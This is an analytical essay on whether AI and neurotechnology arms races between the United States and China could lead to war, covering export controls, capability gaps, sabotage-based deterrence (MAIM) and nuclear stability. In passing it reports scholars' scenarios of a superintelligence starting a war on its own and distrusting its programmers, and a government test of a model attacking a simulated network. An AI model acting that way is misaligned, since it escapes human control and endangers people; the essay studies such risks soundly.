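# Arms races in AI and neurotechnology and the risk of war between great powers

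## Arms races, the security dilemma and the two technologies

In an arms race, rivals build up their military capabilities in response to each other, and faster than they normally would. Some scholars and officials believe that the United States and China are already in one over artificial intelligence (AI). Another could follow over devices that connect brains to machines. Some fear that such a race could end in a war between great powers, which are states able to fight a major war against any other. Most of the concepts behind that fear come from older rivalries.

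The textbook example of an arms race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed every other warship, including Britain's own, so both countries had to start almost from nothing in the type of ship that mattered most. Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year in 1908. The British government had been arguing over whether to order four or six, but in 1909 it ordered eight.

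Neither side needed to want war for this to happen. German leaders could describe their fleet as protection for trade and colonies, while from London it looked like a means of blockade or invasion. Political scientists call this a security dilemma: what one state does to make itself safer makes its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. (The example is not a pure one. Admiral Tirpitz, who designed the German programme, did mean it as leverage against Britain.)

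The danger of the security dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack rather than defend with the technology of the day. A state can respond to a rival's new weapons by spending more on defence if defending is easy, but waiting is risky if attacking is easy. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 most general staffs expected quick victories for whoever attacked, but machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender.

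A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes it is about to be attacked. Around 1904 Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain sink the German fleet in harbour before it could grow. The king thought the idea mad and nothing came of it, but the reasoning was sound given its premises, and it rested on what is called the commitment problem. A state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise.

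War came in 1914 through escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. A crisis in the Balkans drew in one ally after another. By then Germany had shifted much of its new military spending from its navy to its army, and historians still disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war.

### Two dual-use technologies

Modern AI systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Further training enables them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Chinese developers mostly publish their weights, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models, while the leading American firms mostly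 keep theirs secret. Much of the argument about war concerns systems that do not yet exist, or whose existence is disputed: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

A brain-machine interface passes signals between a brain and a machine. Electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull pick up the small electrical pulses that nerve cells use to communicate. Software learns which patterns in these signals go with which intended movement or word, then turns them into commands for a cursor, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser. Some devices also work in the other direction and stimulate nerve cells. Implants require surgery but give a sharper signal than headsets, whose signal is blurred by the skull. These interfaces are a type of neurotechnology, which covers all devices and methods that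 record, interact with or alter the nervous system. Their military uses are still mostly prospective.

Both technologies are dual-use. A decoder that lets a paralysed patient steer a wheelchair could also let an operator steer a drone. AI needs even less adaptation. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, British and American government testers set it to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended targets. The same weights can also help a hospital with its records or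 a firm with its accounting software.

AI makes the security dilemma worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which needs visible facilities and has a narrow range of uses. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a government looking at a rival's new data centre cannot tell what it is for, and a cautious one will assume it is for military use.

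### How competition could become a war

The claim that these technologies could bring great powers to war is several claims in a row, and any one of them can be false while the others are true:

1. States compete over the technology.
2. The competition shifts power between them, or makes them fear that it will.
3. It also speeds up attack and shortens the time that leaders have to decide.
4. Under those conditions a dispute becomes a crisis.
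5. The crisis becomes a war.

Competition over AI does not by itself show much risk of war, since states also compete over electric cars. AI would also have to threaten the balance of power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how it might in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI that improves AI could produce superintelligence very quickly and give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Some analysts they cite worry that such a system could locate an enemy's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that the enemy's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it.

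James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this very unlikely because the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and cut its systems off from outside networks, while the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike. If Fearon is right, AI would shift power between nuclear states much less than in the alarming scenarios. But Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if the strike itself were technically infeasible.

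Rendall and colleagues argue that automating armed forces also raises the risk of war by giving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Leaders would also know less than their predecessors did about the forces on each side, because AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Two governments could therefore enter a confrontation each believing that they would win. The most likely place for such a confrontation is Taiwan, whose political status is in dispute and whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

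Nuclear weapons matter most at the step from crisis to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war merely to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless, such as training software. They think war would be more likely if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

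Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five claims has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. But two of the claims, fear of a power shift and loss of decision time, are alternative routes to war, and either is enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent, and the chance that the argument holds rises to about 31 per cent. A series of individually plausible steps can therefore lead to an improbable conclusion, and refuting one of two alternative steps reduces the danger less than it seems to, because the other could still lead to war.

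### The United States and China in late 2026

American models are ahead of Chinese ones. The lead is usually measured as the number of months since the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied about two. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5; on a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44 per cent against 78. CAISI belongs to one of the two competitors, but its figure deserves more trust than the developer's because it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

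Later estimates are similar. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the gap at six and a half months. In late November, Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited an estimate of six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI and suggested that the gap could widen to nine. The American lead looks substantial in the kind of work most directly relevant to war. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of the simulated network attack, while UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

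*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on an investors' site, gives a similar figure of 2.7 per cent for March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, where users compare two answers and pick the better one. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464. Percentages of such scores mean very little because the scale has no natural zero. A 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model in roughly 56 comparisons out of 100. This is a small lead in user preference, and it is a poor guide to performance on the hardest tasks.

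The United States and China differ most in computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. An analysis by the Institute for Progress, summarised by Heffernan, suggests that an advantage of that size in training would normally give a lead of about 13 months. It also suggests that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

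Washington has tried to preserve the advantage through export controls, though not consistently. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. According to Financial Express in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. PBS News reported in *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) that by May officials had approved 879,868 chips of that class for companies with Chinese ties. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon links to China's military. Approved chips were not necessarily delivered, partly because Beijing was limiting H200 imports to push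 Chinese companies towards domestic processors.

Policy tightened again in November 2026. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. The Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in third countries, a common way to get round the controls. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

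The spending is also lopsided. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $764 billion in capital spending by large American technology companies in 2026, against $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts. Private firms spend this money on data centres and equipment, and it is not part of any defence ministry's budget.

The two governments describe their aims differently. The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence, his administration's term for AI in general, and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). President Xi Jinping had told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation". Kyle Chan, a fellow at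 the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI but want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. China's military and security agencies, however, have long sought AI for attack and defence. Stated aims are weak evidence of what a government would do if AGI came within reach, but China's programmes for industry fit Chan's description.

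The rivals also talk, and in September they agreed on a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, according to the American broadcaster VOA. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, as Rediff reported in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

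Most of this competition is commercial. Private firms build the models and buy the chips, and their customers are mainly businesses and the public, sometimes in the rival country. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), for example, found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy. There is also military competition, but it is harder to measure. The same committee devoted an annex of its report to the Chinese developer Zhipu and the cyber force of China's army, and in 2025 the Pentagon gave four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Whether this amounts to an arms race is disputed, because an arms race is a contest in military capability and most of the spending is for commercial purposes.

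Writers draw three different conclusions about the danger from these facts. The most pessimistic think that states cannot avoid the race and that it leads towards war. Others expect the rivals to keep competing, perhaps for decades, without fighting. A third group thinks governments can still choose not to race.

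## The case that states cannot avoid the race and that it leads towards war

The pessimistic view combines the claims that someone will develop the technology, that states will race for it, and that the race will end in war. Writers often call all three "inevitable", but each claim can be true while the next is false. Many countries have built civilian nuclear reactors without racing one another. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons for forty years without going to war with each other.

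Writers who make this case differ in subject and in how much they claim. The political scientist Daniel McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, argued that competition would push states into human enhancement, the use of technology to raise abilities above their healthy level. Nayef Al-Rodhan (2011), in *The Politics of Emerging Strategic Technologies*, called it inevitable that humans would evolve into "transhumans", people altered beyond present human limits. Maurizio Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applied to AI the theory that states must seek dominance to be safe. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, examined how a militarised superintelligence could lead to war.

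| | Will someone develop the technology? | Will states race for it? | Will the race end in war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntosh (enhancement) | Yes | Yes | He predicts lasting insecurity, not war |
| Al-Rodhan (enhancement) | Yes | Perhaps | He predicts more brutal wars, not more of them |
| Tinnirello (AI) | Possibly | Yes, if his theory is right | He thinks states will probably use AI in war, which is a different claim |
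| Carayannis and Draper (superintelligence) | Yes, if it is possible at all | Yes, they already do | It might, but treaties could reduce the risk |

Read quickly one after another, these works seem to predict an inevitable war. None of them does.

### Why someone would develop the technology

McIntosh thought the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, which includes AI and brain-machine interfaces, would let people redesign their own bodies and minds. He argued that people want enhancements because it feels good to overcome a limit, and because those who adopt them gain an advantage over those who do not. In his view, a drug company that refused to sell enhancements would lose business to one that sold them, and a ban would drive them underground, as the American "war on drugs" did with narcotics.

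Armed forces also want human enhancement, though the methods described here are far from creating a new kind of human being. McIntosh describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to keep soldiers mentally effective for at least 96 hours without sleep, and possibly for more than 168. *Transhumanism and War* (Al-Rodhan, 2015) adds that Britain's defence ministry bought an estimated 24,000 tablets of the stimulant modafinil in 2004, and that a US Air Force laboratory kept soldiers alert for up to 30 hours with electrical stimulation of the brain.

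McIntosh uses a standard model of diffusion, in which early adopters of a technology pay the most and their lead shrinks as costs fall and others catch up. He expects biotechnology to spread as computing did, from a few complex centres to hobbyists at home. Nuclear weapons never spread like that, which helped governments to control them.

McIntosh concludes that regulation is "virtually certain" to fail. He argues that inspectors could not easily verify a ban on technologies with so many uses, that rival states would have little reason to enforce one, and that people disagree about what counts as harm or improvement. As evidence of this disagreement, he cites a 2004 survey of thirty countries in which no two had the same rules on human cloning.

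That evidence is weak, because countries with different rules can still all forbid the same thing. One of McIntosh's own examples supports the opposite view. Scientists had been altering the heritable genes of animals for about twenty years, but there were no confirmed experiments on humans, and he thought such work could already have been under way if people had ignored the legal obstacles. The restraint lasted until 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Regulation delayed the technology but did not stop it altogether, a much better result than McIntosh's summary suggests. He is milder in the body of the article, where he writes that proliferation "could at best be managed and endured".

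A prediction that someone will eventually develop a technology is also hard to prove wrong. McIntosh did give some dates, based on the median judgements of participants in US National Science Foundation conferences. They expected uncrewed combat vehicles by 2020, and these arrived in time. They also expected the human body to be more durable, more energetic and easier to repair by 2025, which has not happened. They expected thought-controlled weapons by 2045.

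### Why states would race for it

A technology can spread without a race, as mobile phones did, but McIntosh expects a race in human enhancement because of the security dilemma: governments that fear being caught by surprise will try to match or exceed a rival's programme. He thinks restraint helps only if everyone can be trusted to practise it, because a society that engineered its members to be gentler would be at the mercy of any society that had not.

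Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, makes a similar argument more carefully. He argues that a state can survive under many policies, but that surviving as a great power is hard. States that reach that rank and keep it behave as if they wanted influence more than security, because competition selects for states that behave that way. Applied to AI, this means that the race can happen even if nobody wants it, since governments that decline to race will not be the great powers of the next generation. On this account, states "cannot avoid" the race only if they want to remain great powers, and a state that stays out can still survive.

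Offensive realism, the theory that Tinnirello uses, leaves states less choice. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer, who developed it, starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. *Mearsheimer, Realism, and the Ukraine War* summarises his conclusion that the surest way for a state to survive is to keep gaining power in the hope of one day dominating the international system. AI that gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage would be the shortest route to dominance, so no great power could safely leave it to another. Tinnirello discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. In an offensive realist's world, a government could not rely on that principle because it could never be sure that its rivals meant to honour it.

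Some officials reason like this. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, argued that the United States should not give up autonomous weapons on its own, since its enemies were not giving up theirs. This is a good argument against restraint by one side, but not against restraint by both. *Global, selective, or both*, a 2026 paper that cites the commission, concludes that only global agreements would prevent an arms race.

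Other scholars dispute offensive realism itself. Glenn Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, praised it as "a major theoretical advance" but thought its pessimism was not fully justified. Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou, in *Back to the Drawing Board*, went further and argued that the brutal world Mearsheimer predicts does not follow from his premises. Defensive realists also start from the premise that no higher authority protects states, but they think states seek security and can have enough of it. If they are right, a great power might settle for AI good enough to protect its nuclear deterrent, and would race for first place only if its leaders believed second place was unsafe. Much of the case for an unavoidable AI race therefore depends on whether leaders believe that being first would bring a decisive advantage.

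A race in enhancement is harder to picture. McIntosh expects countries to pursue different improvements, because a dictator and a free people would not choose the same ones. But states that disagree about what counts as an improvement have little reason to match each other's improvements, unless the difference matters in combat. McIntosh also thinks some countries will attract customers with lax rules, as tax havens do. Al-Rodhan is more cautious than McIntosh and says only that a race to acquire these technologies is "not improbable" in the coming decades.

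### Why the race might end in war

McIntosh expects war to become covert. He borrows from strategists who divide the history of warfare into generations, and imagines a fifth in which each side tries to out-think the other. Such a war would work best if the victim never noticed it. An economic collapse might be an attack or bad luck, and people could "never be sure that war is not already under way".

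Open war could follow if a government mistook an accident for an attack. McIntosh does not make this argument, though one of his examples suggests it. He recalls intelligence analysts who reasoned that nobody finds what an enemy has successfully hidden, and then reported Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of those reports.

Al-Rodhan warns that soldiers who felt less remorse could make war much more brutal and reconciliation afterwards harder, but he does not argue that they would make war more likely.

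Carayannis and Draper (2023), in *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, come closest to predicting a war. Some researchers hope to give a superintelligence goals that reflect what humanity as a whole would want. Carayannis and Draper think it "likely inevitable" that politicians will subvert this plan by insisting on their own version. China, for example, would probably impose the doctrines of Xi Jinping. A Chinese superintelligence could then have very different principles from an American or Russian one, and a rival might attack to prevent its completion. Carayannis and Draper think a nuclear state could even use its nuclear weapons for this.

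If nobody attacks in time, the state that owns the superintelligence could use it to wage war for global domination. Cyberwar is particularly dangerous because attackers can prepare it in secret, and a government that fears a successful surprise attack has a reason to strike first. The superintelligence might also start a war on its own. Carayannis and Draper think this is more likely if politicians hurriedly rewrite its goals for military purposes, because it would then have conflicting goals and trust its programmers less.

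They do not estimate how likely any of this is. Political interference is the step they are surest of and the easiest to believe, since Chinese regulations already require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". But states have lived beside rivals with hostile ideologies for centuries. A superintelligence with foreign values would be a reason for preventive war only if it also gave its owner an advantage that the rival could never make up.

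That condition conflicts with McIntosh's argument about diffusion. If technology spreads quickly and late adopters erode the leader's gains, a lead is worth less and there is less reason to fight over it. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and their developers mostly publish the weights. Pessimists can answer that a lead of a few months would be enough if AI began to improve itself. McIntosh agrees that early adopters would gain a significant advantage from such an "intelligence explosion" if they kept control of their machines. Unlike the argument about diffusion, the case for preventive war therefore depends on very fast progress at the frontier.

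A race could also lead to war without superintelligence. If a race never ends and carries the same risk of war every year, war becomes almost certain in the long run. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of war within fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, and within two hundred years it is about 87 per cent. But this argument assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the total chance never rises above about 18 per cent, however long the race lasts.

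McIntosh's account of the Cold War suggests that the risk of war fell over time. He writes that the superpowers came to accept mutual deterrence, especially after the Cuban missile crisis, and that they developed routines to control their own forces and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of the political scientist Graham Allison's cases of rising powers also ended peacefully. A new race need not follow the same course, since AI changes faster than missiles did and the routines might not keep up. Still, anyone who thinks a long race is likely to end in war has to explain why the two sides would not learn to manage it.

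### Weapons that states have given up

One objection to this case is that states have given up weapons they could have used. Carayannis and Draper count 183 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and 193 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and say that states rarely violate them.

McIntosh would answer that governments could restrain nuclear weapons because few states had them, whereas enhancement technologies have many uses and will reach small groups and individuals. This argument is convincing for gene editing, which needs only a modest laboratory, but much less so for the most advanced AI, because few companies can afford the huge data centres needed to train it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, no treaty can retrieve the copies.

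Realists have a different answer, which Carayannis and Draper summarise in their survey of theories about why states join treaties. They hold that governments sign a treaty when it suits them and ignore it when keeping it would do them more harm than good. On this account, states gave up biological and chemical weapons because they were not very useful, and no state would give up superintelligence, because it would be very useful. But this theory can explain away almost any case, since a realist can always say that a weapon a state gave up was not worth having.

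Carayannis and Draper accept the objection and build on it. They propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty, which would take effect once 40 members of the United Nations had ratified it and would commit its parties not to wage war on other states, including by cyberattack or with AI. A separate convention would ban cyberweapons and weapons based on AGI or superintelligence. They expect states to join partly for their reputations. For this they rely on the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who found in British and American archives that both governments joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions out of self-interest and concern for how others saw them.

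The Geneva Conventions are not a close precedent, because they limit how states treat the wounded, prisoners and civilians, and no government that signed them had to fear that a rival would cheat its way to world domination. Carayannis and Draper admit that their treaty might not stop a state from waging war with a superintelligence, though they expect a violator to meet worldwide opposition. They also concede in *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace* (2023) that treaties cannot readily cope with non-state groups. Still, they think treaties could make war less likely. Al-Rodhan is certain that transhumans are coming, but he wants the world to agree on strict moral and legal guidelines first. Both proposals assume that governments have some choice about how they compete.

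## The case that competition can continue without war

Rivals can compete for decades without fighting if attacking always looks worse than waiting. Some writers think that a large American lead over China would make attacking look worse. Others point to each side's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects. A third group doubts that AI will shift the balance of power enough to be worth a war.

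### A secure lead

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's 2026 statements "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China "and all others" and will continue to do so. Neither the recommendation nor Trump's statements explain why winning would keep the peace.

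In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence well before China and then offer China a deal. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage as large as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Under the deal, the allies would leave China's government alone and share the technology's peaceful benefits, and China would accept their rules on the technology. Aschenbrenner thought China would agree because it could no longer hope to win.

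This is plausible within limits. Wars often begin because both governments expect to gain from fighting, and a very lopsided balance makes that mistake harder. But the present balance is close, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (Wildeford and Delaney) uses the small gap to question whether either country could gain a decisive strategic advantage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that the gap could widen abruptly once AI took over AI research. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, a country that started it seven months before its rival would make 70 months' worth of progress before the rival started.

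That sum covers only research, and weapons must still be manufactured. The rival might also steal the leader's models. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025) that reaching superintelligence a week early would not give a country a decisive advantage, because the advantage depends on the size of the gap between the two sides' capabilities. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get its way, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while suffering almost no harm. An American government with only a decisive advantage might still leave China alone if a few Chinese warheads could survive and reach American cities.

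While the leader is still building its lead, the rival has a motive for preventive war. Aschenbrenner saw this, and wanted the offer to China partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. But the offer faces the commitment problem. Delaney considers a possible solution in which the United States could write into its AI systems' rules that they must never help to overthrow a foreign government, and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He suspects that Washington would not accept such a strict limit. It is also hard to see how Beijing could check that the rule was there.

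States other than China might also launch such an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders' projects or stealing their models. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state that already had AGI might also attack others to remain the only state with it.

The attack might not come. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it, and a government would not go to war over a technology it did not believe in. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, believing that it would put the technology to better use. A government that planned to copy the technology would spy on American laboratories rather than attack them. Chinese leaders might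 also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

Mueller writes that a leading state could discourage an attack by protecting its laboratories and data centres, threatening retaliation, or reassuring its rival, for instance by sharing technology. Each has drawbacks for a state trying to win a race. Protection is expensive and slows the work down, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Threats of retaliation are less convincing against sabotage that nobody can trace. Sharing technology gives away some of the lead.

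A secure lead might well keep the peace once it existed, but the argument is much weaker on how a country could gain that lead without provoking the attack it fears.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject the idea of an AGI Manhattan Project because they do not expect rivals to sit still for it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They think that the threat of sabotage already hangs over any country that makes a bid for dominance, and that governments should turn it into a stable form of deterrence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a play on the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. It works roughly as follows:

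1. Each government spies on its rival's leading AI projects.
2. It watches for a bid for dominance. The clearest sign would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human researchers involved.
3. It warns the rival to stop and makes clear what will follow.
4. If the rival carries on, it sabotages the project, first covertly and then with open cyberattacks on training runs, data centres or their power supply.
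5. If cyberattacks fail, it threatens to bomb the data centres and may do so.
6. The rival expects all this from the start, so it slows down or negotiates.

Delaney extends the ladder in both directions. At the low end, China might hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Higher up, it might assassinate researchers, or attack data centres with conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. At the extreme, it might explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to burn out electronics across much of the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one below it.

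Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before a rival's AI project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that AI projects are easy targets, at least for now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that a country could not easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. A blockade of the supply chain for advanced chips could delay a project for months or years.

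*Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives three conditions for such a scheme to work. Outsiders must be able to see when AI development reaches a certain level, they must be able to interrupt it, and the interruption must prevent the creation of AI smarter than humans. Critics have disputed each of these conditions.

The most obvious problem is that a government may not know how far its rival's AI has advanced. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, three analysts at the research institute RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, warned that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. A sudden breakthrough could also leave it no time to attack. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might misjudge the significance of American progress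 even if they had accurate reports of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. That is true of the blind spots, but MAIM encourages governments to act on what they think they see, which makes a mistake more dangerous. The agreed warnings help if governments would otherwise attack one another's projects without them, but if governments would otherwise do nothing, the doctrine creates the danger it is supposed to manage.

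The critics also say that MAIM has no clear threshold. A nuclear strike is a definite event, but a company can gradually automate its research and enlarge its data centres without ever giving a rival an obvious moment to act. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. Abecassis worries that fully recursive self-improvement might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond.

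Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about speed by saying that most projections allow months or years. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. No one knows precisely what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO never responded. But everyone can tell when the power goes out or a jet crosses a border, while gradual automation inside a private company offers no such moment. The better reply is that a state could use early, limited sabotage to show its rival where the threshold was. This could work if the rival took a cyberattack as a warning and not as the start of a war.

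A more fundamental objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter states. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up for fear of sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged. If it carries on and escapes sabotage, it could win everything, so it may as well try. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

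Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racing state would face other disadvantages. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. If it ignored repeated warnings, it would also reveal its hostile intentions, and other states could then justify stronger measures. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the state would be deterred by the prospect of an ordinary war with a nuclear power rather than by the loss of its AI project.

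Delaney, who also co-wrote one of the critiques, estimates how likely the argument is to hold. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

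Delaney's figures also imply a probability of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. That would not always mean war, since the Americans might simply carry on in better-protected data centres. But on these figures, serious sabotage would fail to make the United States back down two times in five. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and small changes to them would alter the result a good deal.

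Defenders of MAIM see sabotage as a stopgap. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of it would push governments towards inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are, because each side would rather see what the other is doing than live in a permanent emergency. If they are right, the dangerous period of relying on threats of sabotage would be short.

### A smaller shift than feared

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree about strategy, but both assume that superintelligence could make one country dominant. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon disputes that assumption. He does not think AGI would enable its owner to conquer a state with well-protected nuclear weapons, or to coerce it on any vital issue.

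Fearon's favourite example is North Korea, which has less than half as many people as South Korea and 7 per cent as many as the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. The United States now has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it cannot safely invade and has not stopped the Kim regime from developing nuclear weapons. It would not help much if AI made the American economy even larger.

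He compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To get out of this situation, a state would need a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Besides decoys and random movement, Fearon suggests other ways to thwart both. If AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where no enemy ship could hunt them. Fearon credits a colleague with this idea. If AI perfected missile defence, an enemy could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the defended country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already been developing Poseidon,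 a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Some of these remedies are alarming. A government that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its ports might well start the war the bomb was meant to prevent. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers. His argument shows that a defender could probably recover from an AI breakthrough, but it is less reassuring about the months or years that recovery would take.

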